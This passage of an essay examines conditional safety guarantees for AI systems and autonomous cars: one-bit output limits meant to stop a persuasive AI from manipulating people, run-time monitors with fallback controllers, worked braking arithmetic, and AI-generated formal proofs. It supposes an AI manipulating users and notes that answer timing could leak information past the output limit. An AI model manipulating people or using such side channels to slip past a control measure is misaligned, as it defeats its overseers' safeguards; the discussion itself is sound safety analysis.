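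Ammann's answer works well for physical movement but is much harder to apply to psychological influence. In the corridor example, the disc around the pedestrian is accurate without being exact, and it is small enough to be useful if the robot looks only half a second ahead. The set of things someone might do after a conversation with a persuasive AI is so large that a model containing all of them would rule out almost every conversation. A critic commenting on Ammann's reply asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology.

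Another commenter sketched a possible method in which the designer assumes that an AI cannot manipulate anyone with fewer than N bits of information, lets each use of the AI convey at most one bit, and limits the number of uses. Ammann describes how to achieve the one-bit limit by requiring a proof that the AI's solution is the only correct one, so that the AI can only provide that solution or decline. This defines a set H, but the commenter admits that nobody knows a safe value of N. The time the AI takes to answer could also carry information that the limit doesn't count.

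In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the world model matches reality. This seems right for models of people. Moving the problem can still be worthwhile, because a written list of assumptions about people is easier to inspect than a neural network, but the assumptions may still be false.

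### Monitors and fallbacks

A common compromise is for the designer to prove worst-case properties of the parts that the system controls, such as its braking, and to write down the assumptions about people. A monitor checks these assumptions while the system runs, and a fallback takes over if one fails.

Ammann describes one such design, the black-box simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller that nobody fully trusts with a simple baseline controller. Before each step, the verifier only has to check that the baseline controller could still bring the system to safety afterwards, not prove that the advanced controller is safe forever. If the check fails, the baseline controller takes over at once.

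A car drives at 10 metres per second, brakes at 5 metres per second squared and makes a decision every half second. It needs 10 metres to stop and covers 5 metres before its next decision. If someone at the kerb might step out at any time, the baseline controller must therefore start braking 15 metres before the crossing. A designer who wants the car to keep moving can assume that people stay on the kerb when the car is within 15 metres of the crossing, and use a monitor to detect anyone who steps off it.

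Suppose a car is travelling at 36 km/h when a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead, and the monitor takes half a second to react. The car begins to brake with 7 metres left and hits the pedestrian at about 20 km/h. The fallback makes the collision less severe but does not prevent it. At 18 km/h, the car would have stopped within 5 metres. A monitored assumption supports a safety guarantee only if the monitor detects violations early enough for the fallback to prevent harm.

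Equilibrium assumptions are hard to monitor because they specify what people would do in situations that haven't arisen, and a monitor can observe only what people actually do. A pedestrian standing at the kerb may be giving way, or may be about to step out, expecting the car to stop, and both look the same. By the time the monitor can distinguish them, it may be too late to brake.

Monitoring a whole fleet works better, at least for detecting gradual change. With a million encounters a day, a rise in the rate of stepping out from one to two in 10,000 would produce about 200 cases a day instead of 100, which is far more than chance would explain. The operator could then slow the cars down. A rise from one to two in a million would take a couple of weeks to detect.

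Hatfield-Dodds calls run-time monitoring an excellent idea, but adds that it would be pointless if we really had a guarantee. This is true of an unconditional guarantee, but a conditional one needs a monitor because the proof cannot show that its condition holds. In that case, the term "guaranteed safe" somewhat overstates the result.

The fallback also rests on assumptions, since braking is safe only if the brakes work, the road isn't icy, the driver behind stops and nobody walks into the stationary car. Engineers can test the first two fairly well, but the other two are again about people. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a car also cannot simply switch itself off while moving. They suggest a backup system that has a more modest goal and relies on weaker assumptions about its surroundings, with several levels of backup if necessary.

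Each level helps only to the extent that it fails for different reasons from the one before. A shared cause can make both fail, as with the nurse who misses the same setting twice. Fog, for example, can lead a pedestrian to misjudge the car and also hide the pedestrian from the monitor.

A fallback can make violations more common, as the emergency stops in Soni and Fox's experiment suggest. If a fallback halves the chance that a violation causes harm but people respond by committing twice as many violations, the expected harm is unchanged. The model should therefore also include how people respond to the fallback.

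Another option, suggested by Dalrymple and colleagues, is to deploy a system for a limited time, then shut it down or move it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Each new proof can start from what people are doing now, so it needs predictions over a shorter period. But a year of one-minute guarantees still covers a year of human behaviour, and the small chances of failure in each minute add up.

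### What cheaper proofs change

AI is quickly reducing the work needed to produce proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that used to take experts years. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that it doesn't matter if an AI sometimes writes nonsense in a proof, because a small, verified program checks every step and rejects invalid proofs.

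Claude's no-crash proofs also depend on a model, but of a computer rather than of pedestrians. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover inputs of less than 64 megabytes in a modelled processor and operating system. A program can enforce this size limit by refusing larger files, but a car cannot refuse a pedestrian whose behaviour falls outside its model.

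Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. When a system includes people, being able to produce proofs easily could help its designer choose assumptions more carefully. The designer could repeat a proof for many crash penalties, error rates and walking speeds, find which ones the result depends on, and collect data on those first. But the designer could also use the same tools to search for any assumption that makes the proof succeed, such as "pedestrians always give way", and the proof checker would accept the result.
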